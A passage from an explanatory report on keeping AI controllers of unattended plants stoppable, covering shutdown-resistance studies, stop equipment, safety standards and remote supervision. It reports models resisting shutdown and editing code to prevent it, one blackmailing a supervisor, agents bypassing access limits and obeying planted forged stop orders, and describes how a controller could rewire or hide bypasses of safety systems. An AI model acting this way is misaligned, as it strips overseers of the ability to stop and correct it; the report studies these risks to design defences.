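The controller's confidence also matters. If it were 99% sure that the well was clean, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring to someone who always answered would be worth 9.9. Where silence means stop, deferring would be better than acting only if people answered more than 98% of the time. A controller that has run a plant alone for months may have become very sure of its judgement, rightly or wrongly, just when people are hardest to reach.

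People make mistakes too, especially at a distance. If the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, the value of deferring falls from 8 to 8 − 12*e*. Even with a perfect link, the engineer must be wrong less than a third of the time for deferring to be better than acting. If the engineer answers 70% of the time and the controller stops when it gets no answer, that limit falls to about 19%.

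All these figures assume that the controller is trying to do what people want. If its goal is instead to deliver as many litres as possible, learning that the engineer objects gives it no reason to stop.

### Models that kept themselves running

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut the computer down. It could make that request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown.

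Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else. In the worst condition Schlatter and colleagues tested, a model interfered with shutdown in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

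The researchers were surprised that models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system message than in the user's message. This makes a plant designer's job harder because, in Chen's experiments on summarised records, rules survived best in the system message. The most durable place for a shutdown rule may therefore also be one where models obey it less often.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extends Palisade Research's test to a robot dog, which a language model controlled as it patrolled a room containing a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, for example by altering the relevant code. Telling it to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it. Ten physical trials are too few to estimate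 the rate reliably, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, but they do show that the behaviour can carry over from software to a physical robot.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributes the maths result to unclear instructions. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. With the original instructions, the model complied 7% of the time. Warning it in advance to allow a shutdown raised this to 84%. In the remaining cases, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its work, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

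When the instructions stated that shutdown came before everything else and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials. It did so in another 1,000 even after the team told it that a newer model would replace it and that its files would be wiped. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini complied in 500 trials each. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown order came after they had finished the maths.

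The team concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, but they didn't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They regarded the original result as a sign of accident risk, in which a model does harm because nobody made its priorities clear. They also tested Palisade's own clarified instructions, which worked less well than theirs. A small independent check produced results consistent with both teams' findings. A participant in a one-week project run by the training organisation BlueDot found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's.

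One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that clear instructions may outweigh the model's reason to stay on without removing it. The models still worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and developers can correct that only in the cases they anticipate. A member of the team replied that a tendency to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay switched on, and that the experiment gave evidence only of the first.

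The models always accepted shutdown when they had nothing left to do, but a controller that supplies a city with water never finishes its task, so this result is less relevant to a waterworks than to a maths test. Even in conditions identical to the test, 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Thorstad draws a fairly reassuring conclusion. Most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of 13, no trial put anyone in danger, and the study used a single task. He thinks the experiments show that people should give shutdown orders clearly and explain them. That is sound advice for a plant, although the people giving the order during a disaster may have little time to word it well.

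### Genuine and forged orders

Newer models generally do better. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stop request at various points in recorded sessions of AI agents working on software, then observed what the agent did next. It tested seven models in 63,000 trials, using six kinds of request, such as a plain order to stop, a production emergency and a notice that the task had been cancelled. Each agent could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator.

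Agents failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of tasks, 1.4% in another and 3.6% in a third, which involved work at a computer's command line. Results for that third set varied widely between models. Biyani and colleagues also ran it without the signature check, and separately planted fake stop orders in files that the agents read as part of their work:

| Model | Ignored a genuine order, signature check available | Ignored a genuine order, no signature check | Stopped for a planted order, no signature check |
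|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check orders, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for forgeries. At a waterworks, engineers could not shut down a controller that ignored them, but if it obeyed any message containing the word "stop", a vandal or a corrupted maintenance log could cut off the water. Signed orders greatly reduced this trade-off for most models, but they work only if someone who holds a key can still reach the plant.

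In the tasks drawn from real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply with a shutdown order came after the agent had checked the order's signature and found it valid. Some agents explained that they had work to finish. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because it had completed a repair but not yet submitted it. Another order gave a nearly exhausted computing budget as the reason for stopping, and Kimi K3 took this as a cue to finish quickly. A controller might respond in the same way to an order that mentions low fuel.

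Agents were most likely to stop when the reason given in the order was that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the result. People can't honestly give an automated waterworks' controller that reason, because they still need the water.

In the runs without a signature check, the agent carried on without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of failures to stop. Operators who waited for a refusal would therefore miss most failures. They would need a separate measurement, such as a meter showing whether the pump had stopped.

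These trials tested only how agents responded to one request. The software blocked any further commands from the agents, and an agent that answered "stop" didn't have to show that it would stay stopped. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would have scored perfectly. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Claude 4 tried something similar. It learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A controller that writes the only reports on a plant's condition would have subtler ways to influence the decision to shut it down.

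### Working around a barrier

A controller can also fail to stop at a barrier, such as a locked door or a missing permission, when nobody has ordered it to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real computer systems that its developers hadn't intended. It used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a live website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

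None of the four categories involves disobeying a shutdown order, and the cases look more like persistence than self-preservation. An assessment Anthropic published in September, about more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises, suggests the same. The models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to conceal what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still carried out the attack, even though it acknowledged that the harm was more likely to be real.

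Persistence of this kind could be dangerous at a plant because many of its safety measures are barriers. A controller trying to restore the water supply may not distinguish a locked valve or an automatic pressure cut-out from any other obstacle. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. An isolated plant can't use the same protection because its controller has to stay connected to the pumps.

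Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require the company's own models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide the models that Microsoft develops from 2027.

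Microsoft's draft uses wording similar to what worked for Google DeepMind's team, but Microsoft would train the priority into the model instead of repeating it in each instruction. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, so there are no results to judge it by.

At a waterworks, the rule about failing the task would work well for a pressure limit, because a burst main is worse than a dry one. It would work badly for a staffing rule that forbids running the chlorine plant without a technician on site. If the technicians were in quarantine, the controller would have to either leave the region without safe water or break the rule, which is what Microsoft's draft is meant to prevent. The people who write the plant's rules would have to state beforehand which rules lapse in an emergency and who can declare one.

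## Stop equipment and safe states

Engineers install separate equipment that can stop a machine when something goes wrong, even if the machine's controller has crashed. This equipment would also work against a controller that ignored a shutdown order. People test and repair it in today's plants, but in a self-sufficient plant the controller's own robots would do that work, which could make the equipment much less independent of the controller.

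### From sensor to valve

The simplest stop device is the emergency stop, a button that halts a machine when someone presses it. Engineers treat it as a backup to guards and automatic trips. An unattended plant has nobody to press the button, but a watchdog timer works without people. The controller has to reset the timer every second or so, before it counts down to zero. If the controller freezes, the timer runs out and stops the machine. But if the controller runs normally while working towards the wrong goal, it will keep resetting the timer, and the timer won't stop the machine.

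A safety instrumented system can deal with that case because it measures the physical process instead of checking on the controller. Suppose the region's power station has a gas-fired boiler that normally runs at 60 bar. If the pressure passes 66 bar, the safety system shuts off the fuel:

1. Three sensors, separate from the controller's own, measure the steam pressure.
2. A logic unit compares the readings. If at least two are above 66 bar, it cuts the current to a small pilot valve.
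3. The pilot valve releases the compressed air that holds the main fuel valve open.
4. A spring closes the fuel valve, and the burner goes out.

With this voting rule, one faulty sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause one. Electricity and compressed air hold the fuel valve open, so a cut cable or failed compressor shuts the boiler down instead of leaving it unprotected. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends this principle of shutting down on loss of power or air. It also recommends keeping the safety system independent of the controller, which can mean separate sensors, cables and power supplies. HSE warns that the valve or switch that carries out the shutdown is often the least reliable part, and that an ordinary control valve may not stop the flow completely.

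### Safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission set reliability targets for these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs), with bands that appear in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*:

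| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

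The middle columns apply to systems that rarely have to act, such as the boiler trip. The last column applies to systems that act often or continuously.

HSE doesn't let designers assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the boiler trip fails one time in 200, which is within SIL 2, the two would fail together only about once in 2,300 years. That calculation assumes the trip is independent of the controller. If the controller can disable the trip, the figure falls back towards 11 years. An alarm would offer much less protection than the trip, because HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and one time in 100 at best.

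A stuck valve gives no sign of its condition until the system needs it, so reliability depends heavily on testing. For a single valve, the average probability of failure when needed is roughly:

λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and *T* is the time between full tests. A valve that sticks once in 100 years on average has an average probability of 0.005 of failing when needed if it is tested every year. If it goes four years without a test, the average rises to 0.02 and the valve drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Robots could do the testing, but people would then depend on the controller's report that the valve had closed, unless a separate sensor reported it to them directly.

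### Where the guidance puts AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) considers three uses of AI: serving as part of a safety function, controlling equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and helping to design safety functions. It notes that some standards explicitly forbid AI in safety systems, and warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The second use best suits a self-sufficient plant, because the plant's controller may have to adapt while its stop equipment stays the same.

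Nine government cybersecurity agencies give similar advice in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025). They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, and they tell operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI control.

The standards are changing. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The draft described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI software into three classes. The draft applies to class I, and to class II only when used with a companion specification, ISO/IEC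 TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, although designers can still use SILs for the hardware that runs it. The companion specification isn't finished either, as its volume of worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

Laboratories that already let AI agents run equipment take a similar approach. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" and setting speed, travel and exposure limits in the equipment's firmware where possible. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent ran a coating machine under the same interlocks as its human operators, but nobody tested whether the interlocks would withstand a deliberate attempt to bypass them.

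A simulation can also screen commands before they reach the machinery. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, together at least 72.0 mm across, into a trough 71.2 mm long. In another experiment, it did not stop the agent from mixing liquids badly, and a person diagnosed the fault from video. With a simulation like this, a plant would need its safety system less often, but the simulation can't replace that system.

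### When "off" is dangerous

Shutting off the boiler's burner is safe only if water keeps flowing through the boiler while it is hot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled machines, explains that the machinery standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the halt. Emergency stops must normally be category 0 or 1, but the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard.

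The usual way to stop a machine is to cut its power, but a walking humanoid robot falls over without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a stop system around a walking robot using certified industrial components. When a person crosses a light beam, a safety computer sends a stop signal. In a conventional machine, two heavy-duty switches would then cut the power. The walking robot has to stop and keep its balance, which requires its walking software, running on a computer that isn't safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore could not certify the last part of the stop system. A plant that used wheeled robots or fixed arms for repairs would avoid most of this problem.

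Larger equipment also needs a safe way to stop. Metal left in a cooling furnace solidifies and can wreck it. A nuclear reactor still produces roughly 6% of its full heat just after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems and three cores melted. Some chemical reactors can overheat if the stirring stops. When a waterworks loses pressure, dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes, so the supply may be unsafe even after the pumps restart. In a sealed habitat on the Moon, switching off the air system would eventually kill everyone inside.

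HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as closing a valve or removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep working. Active protection is only as reliable as the electricity, water and air it uses. If the power station powered its own emergency cooling pumps, a full stop would also cut off the pumps needed to make it safe, so they would need a separate supply.

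### Four levels of stop

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, contrasts the simple stop of an escalator with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. A self-sufficient plant could take this further with several levels of stop, so that people wouldn't have to choose between letting everything run and losing everything. Suppose the region has a site with a power station, a waterworks that delivers 40 million litres a day, a workshop that makes spare parts, and robots that are building a second pumping station. Its stop system could have four levels:

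1. **Halt growth.** The robots put down their loads, prop up the half-built pumping station and stop building. Repairs and the production of spares continue. The only cost is delay, so people could use this level on suspicion alone.
2. **Halt production.** The workshop empties its furnace before letting it cool, then stops making parts. The robots carry on with repairs from stock. If the pumps use twelve seals a year and the store holds nine, this can continue for about nine months.
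3. **Hold essential services.** The robots park, a breaker disconnects them and the AI controller, and a simple fixed program runs the boiler and pumps. The region still has water, but nobody repairs anything.
4. **Full stop.** The plant fills its reservoir and people warn the region. The plant then shuts down the pumps, seals off the chlorine, cools the boiler and opens the main breakers. With 80 million litres in store, the region has water for two days at normal use, or eight if it rations itself to 10 million litres a day.

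The third level is the most useful against a controller that has gone wrong, because it removes the controller without cutting off the water. How long the water supply lasts depends on the machinery. Suppose three pumps are running, the region needs two, and each runs for two years on average before it fails. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the first comes after eight months on average and the second a year later, so the supply lasts 20 months on average. But there is a one-in-eight chance of losing two pumps within six months. People could repair or replace the controller before the supply falls short, if they could reach the site.

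Restarting is harder without staff. HSE says that trips shouldn't reset themselves without adequate justification, and a different survey with the same short title, *Physical AI* (2026), advises returning to normal only once there is evidence that the cause has gone. An engineer at an ordinary plant can check the equipment and restart it, but at an isolated plant a false alarm could leave the pumps off until somebody arrived. Designers might allow one automatic restart for a water pump, where a long stoppage is the greater danger, but none for a boiler that has exceeded its pressure limit.

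### Independence after repairs

HSE expects a plant's managers to prevent unauthorised modifications, control who can override a trip, and keep faulty spares away from good ones. At an unattended plant, the controller would be responsible for all of this. It might also be able to change the control system itself, since *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that build and later change such systems, and demonstrates this on physical equipment.

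The controller could do damage without a bad motive. If one of the boiler's safety sensors failed and there was no spare, the controller could connect the safety system to one of its own pressure sensors, which would look like a sensible repair. If it did this twice, two faulty readings from its own sensors could outvote the remaining safety sensor, and the boiler could pass 66 bar without tripping.

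The manufacturer could prevent many such repairs by sealing the sensors, logic and valve in one unit. Robots could still lay a pipe around the fuel valve, and protection would end when the last spare unit failed.

Having another site make the parts would keep the controller from designing or building its own stop equipment. But this arrangement fails in much the same way when deliveries stop, and a design flaw at the supplier could disable the stop equipment at every plant it serves. It also deliberately reduces the plant's closure, although a few small, long-lasting units would be fairly cheap to store.

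A human inspector could find a bypass by following the pipes and checking that the fuel stops. If someone came every six months, a bypass would last three months on average before discovery. Visits at unpredictable times would be better, because a controller hiding a bypass could remove it before a scheduled visit. During a pandemic, one healthy inspector might be able to do these checks even if there weren't enough staff to run the plant, but a lunar factory without a crew would have nobody to do them.

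In the 1980 NASA study, people on Earth would be able to cut power to one factory, a group or all of them without anyone on site. They would send a predetermined signal over a special channel to disconnect each factory's main power bus, the conductor that distributes its electricity.

The power cut depends on a working link and on a receiver and breaker that the factory's robots might maintain and could therefore rewire. Robots with charged batteries would also keep moving for a while. Cutting the main bus is a category 0 stop for the whole factory, so molten rock would set in the furnaces. At a waterworks, the same kind of cut would stop the pumps. Designers could reduce the harm from a full shutdown by giving growth, production and essential services separate buses, each with its own breaker, so that the same kind of signal could trigger a graded stop.

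### False and hostile stop orders

People can be hurt if nobody presses an escalator's stop button in an emergency, or if someone presses it without good reason. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he later died. Failing to stop AI systems also seems to be common. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed with two language models, nobody stopped the system. However, an unnecessary stop at a waterworks could kill far more people than one on an escalator.

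Some stop orders will come from attackers. *PLCBench* (2026) notes that past attacks such as Stuxnet and Triton reached industrial control or protection functions, and the NASA team wanted its factories to resist corrupt commands from outside and from their own machines. A plant should therefore check the digital signature on any remote stop order. The order should name the plant and the level of stop, and include a number that the plant accepts only once, so that an attacker can't record a genuine order and send it again. The stop equipment should check orders itself, because a controller given that job could reject genuine ones. An emergency button beside a single machine needs no signature, since a person in danger has no time for one and pressing the button by mistake stops only that machine.

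A two-person rule guards against a stolen key or one person's bad judgement, but it makes genuine orders harder to send. Suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 70% chance of being reachable in a disaster and a 1% chance that an attacker has stolen their key. If these chances are independent:

| Keys needed | Chance that people can send an order | Chance that an attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 4.9% |
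| 2 | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.001% |

The number of keys required could rise with the harm a false order would do. One key might be enough to halt growth, two to disconnect the controller, and three to cut off the water.

A genuine order can have unintended effects, and signatures don't protect a plant from those. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A waterworks controlled by one of these models over the internet would have lost its controller. A plant in a resilience plan would need to run its model on site or be able to keep essential services running without it.

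### Should a machine refuse an order?

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, that a safe machine must sometimes refuse an order. For example, a robot guide dog should refuse if its blind owner tells it to cross while a car is running a red light. They would let people override a refusal that protects only the person giving the order, if that person has the authority and accepts liability. They would allow an override in an emergency if the machine itself is at risk, but never if obeying would endanger other people. The paper reports no experiments.

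A rule that lets a controller refuse any order that endangers people, with no way to overrule it, would be dangerous if a plant applied it to stop orders. Shutting down a waterworks endangers everyone who drinks its water, so the controller could refuse every full stop. A controller whose goal had drifted might sincerely judge that stopping was unsafe, and people observing it couldn't easily tell a justified refusal from shutdown resistance.

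There is still a good case for letting the controller object. It may detect that the boiler is too hot to lose its cooling water, or that the engineers have named the wrong pump. Conventional interlocks already block some orders for similar reasons, for example by keeping the cooling valve open until the boiler's temperature falls. Engineers write these rules in advance and can test them much more easily than a model's judgement.

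A plant could combine the two. Fixed interlocks would enforce the safe sequence of steps, and the controller could object to a stop order and ask the key holders to confirm it, but not block it. The stop equipment would carry out the order once they confirmed it, or after ten minutes if they hadn't withdrawn it. Ten minutes would be too long for a chlorine leak or a boiler above its pressure limit, so automatic trips would act on those at once, without input from the controller.

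## Supervising a plant from far away

A controller's objection to a stop order can change the outcome only if it reaches someone before the plant stops. A ten-minute delay before the stop is long enough if the engineers are in the next town, but if the plant were on Mars, at its average distance from Earth, it would stop before the objection arrived. People can still supervise a plant that far away, but they have to make most decisions in advance and in more general terms.

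### How delay limits control

There are four main levels of remote supervision. Under direct control, an engineer watches the readings and opens a valve. Under plan approval, the controller plans the switch to a reserve well, then waits for permission. People can also set goals and limits, such as a target of 40 million litres a day and a ban on using the contaminated eastern well, and leave the rest to the controller. Finally, they can review the controller's actions afterwards and correct its instructions. A plant can use all four at once, but as delays grow, direct control and then plan approval become too slow for more and more decisions.

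A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. For Mars, the round trip averages 25 minutes and varies between about 6 and 44 minutes as the planets move. News of a problem has to reach Earth before an order can go back, so a person on Earth can prevent harm only if:

time before harm > round-trip delay + time to decide

With some illustrative times, this rules out the following decisions for people on Earth:

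| Decision | Time before harm | Plant on the Moon | Plant on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a robot arm before it hits a pipe | 1 second | Too late | Too late |
| Steer a slow vehicle around a rock | 20 seconds | Possible | Too late |
| Respond to rising boiler pressure | 10 minutes | Possible | Too late |
| Change wells as a filter clogs | 6 hours | Possible | Possible |
| Ration a scarce catalyst | 3 months | Possible | Possible |

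On Earth, signal delay is usually negligible, but limited contact can have the same effect as a long delay. If quarantined engineers can connect to a waterworks only once every 12 hours, a fault goes unseen for six hours on average, which for most decisions is worse than the signal delay to Mars.

Sliwa, Harrison and colleagues, in *Automation and Robotics Considerations for a Lunar Base*, recommend that every machine be able to run by itself, under an operator on site or under a remote operator. Designers would decide in advance who has priority. People might always outrank the software, and a person on site would outrank a remote operator in most circumstances. Ranking the person on site higher makes sense because the remote operator works from older information. At a plant without staff, however, this order gives the lowest priority to the control software, which alone has current information.

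### An AI system in charge of a spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a probe 122 million km from Earth. A signal took just over 13.5 minutes to travel there and back (Rayman, 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). Operators could send Remote Agent a timed list of commands, a finished plan or only goals (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). Its main goals were to spend an hour a day on navigation and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. One part of the software made plans, a second carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft.

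Remote Agent took over on Monday 17 May. Its planner soon behaved differently from an identical planner on Earth, because the two had different files of target asteroids. The mismatch did no harm, but it shows a weakness in approving a plant's plans by testing them on a copy, which may not match the plant. The team then simulated a camera that would not switch off. Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power use.

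At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, operators realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop at the expected time. Two parts of the software were each waiting for the other, a fault known as a deadlock. This had never happened in ground tests, despite thousands of opportunities. Other readings showed the software as healthy, so a simple "still running" signal might have misled the operators. They noticed the fault because they knew the plan and saw that a step was missing.

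The operators sent commands to gather more information, then ended the run that afternoon. A backup command that Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine shut the engine down. NASA JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* says the software provided all the clues to the fault, but according to Rayman, some came from the operators' commands.

Engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the team took about ten hours to prepare a new six-hour run, with a procedure ready in case the deadlock returned. During that run, on Friday, a missing message left Remote Agent with an incorrect estimate of the engine's state, again without harm.

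The experiment met all its objectives and showed that software could turn general goals into working plans on a distant spacecraft. But the two runs lasted less than two days in total, and a team of specialists was watching. In an unattended plant, the same deadlock could have gone unnoticed until the plant ran out of something it needed.

### How Mars rovers share decisions with people

NASA's Perseverance rover has worked on Mars since February 2021. People choose its destinations, mark areas it must avoid and set limits, such as how much its wheels may slip. The rover then finds a path between the rocks and stops if it can't. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had driven 42.3 km by December 2025, more than 90% of it autonomously.

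That percentage overstates the rover's independence. The rover chose its own way around obstacles for about 75% of the distance. For another 15%, according to figures for 2024 in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025), it mapped the ground but followed the path people had sent, whatever the map showed.

People also take over when the rover can't navigate on its own. In March 2024, it reached ground so rocky that its software could not find a route. For two months, planners on Earth sent it only as far as they could safely see. Those drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres when the rover drove itself. The robotics team for this one rover has had up to 60 engineers and sends commands for nearly every Martian day.

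Nobody can visit the Perseverance rover on Mars, so engineers mostly repair it by changing its software and settings. After several of its brakes closed too early, they halted driving for two weeks, found the cause and changed nine settings. Maimone and colleagues report that changes made to protect the brakes later caused a different motor fault, which took another adjustment to fix. Remote repairs therefore need checking afterwards, even when they solve the original problem.

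Sometimes people decide to relax a safety limit. On one featureless stretch, the rover kept stopping because its cameras could not measure how far it had moved. Planners turned off the automatic stop and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could still free itself after its wheels had spun in place for that distance. A plant's automated controller might be able to make the same calculation, but it should not be able to switch off its own protection.

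In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models took over part of the planners' work by choosing the waypoints for two Perseverance drives, of 210 and 246 metres (NASA JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. People can check this thoroughly when a vehicle gets one plan a day, but probably not when a plant's controller makes hundreds of decisions a day.

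### Trucks and trains run from Perth

The mining company Rio Tinto supervises mines in Western Australia from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 km away. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that Rio Tinto has more than 360 self-driving trucks, with about one controller for every 25. The trucks follow set courses and stop by themselves for obstacles, and sometimes just for rough roads. Controllers coordinate the trucks and confirm that other vehicles are visible to the system before those vehicles enter the trucks' area. The BBC gives no figure for how often controllers intervene.

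Repair crews are always nearby. One of these mines has just over 50 driverless trucks and about 400 workers on site at any time. Most of those workers may have nothing to do with truck repairs, but the mine is still far from unattended.

Automation seems to have made mining safer. University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites a mine where truck incidents fell by more than 90% over four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. The figure comes from a single mine, and other changes may have contributed. Robin Burgess-Limerick, a professor at the same university, told the BBC that controllers' workload can become overwhelming, and that people near the trucks can trust them too much.

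Rio Tinto's ore trains, which are about 2.5 km long, also run without drivers. They stop automatically if equipment drags on the track, something blocks a level crossing or a sensor detects a collision. Jackson wrote in *Railway Gazette International* in 2019 that after a collision alarm, a controller watches the recorded video and decides whether the train may continue. An overheated axle bearing limits the train to 40 km/h until its next defined stopping point. Rapid-response teams of former drivers are stationed around the network to make minor repairs or drive a stopped train by hand. Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues write in *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System* that a separate team in Perth monitors the locomotives and requests maintenance, so the train controllers don't have to.

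In May 2024, a driverless train hit the broken-down train it had been sent to recover. The Mining and Energy Union says a controller sent an override to the wrong train, even though a supervisor had to check and approve it. The union believes nobody should ever send that type of override to a driverless train. Rio Tinto told Trains (*Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*) that it was confident its signalling, software and procedures were safe.

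If the union's account is right, requiring a second person's approval did not prevent the mistake. A second person may add little protection if both people rely on the same information. An automatic check on the train could have rejected an override intended only for trains with drivers. A waterworks could similarly reject a command for a pump that it doesn't have or that a technician has isolated for repair.

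### Offshore platforms with nobody on board

Some offshore oil and gas platforms come closer to working unattended. Ramboll's *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016) counts more than 1,000 of them in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico and 148 among the 590 platforms in British waters. How long a platform can run between visits depends mainly on how much equipment it has. Complex ones with processing equipment typically run for one to five weeks, while minimal ones, with no crane or processing equipment, are meant to run for six months to two years.

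Operators on another platform or on shore monitor an unstaffed platform's wells and can shut them down remotely. Restarting may require a visit if the shutdown began on the platform itself, although at some minimal platforms operators can check the equipment by camera and reset it remotely. Designers try to avoid repairs on board by having crews replace whole modules, such as a complete valve actuator. Replacing modules would also suit repair robots, as long as the plant had spares.

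One example is Oseberg H, off Norway, which has no living quarters or toilet. Equinor planned one or two maintenance campaigns a year, according to its *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018). These campaigns can involve many people. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports that 18 people were on board in May 2025 when the gangway to their support ship failed. A helicopter evacuated them, and the platform had to shut down.

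These platforms can run for long periods because designers left out most of what would need attention. The platforms send their oil and gas elsewhere for processing, often to a platform with a crew. Planners could simplify a waterworks in the same way, such as by using gravity instead of pumps where the land allows, but they can't remove the boiler from a steam power station.

### What supervisors need to see

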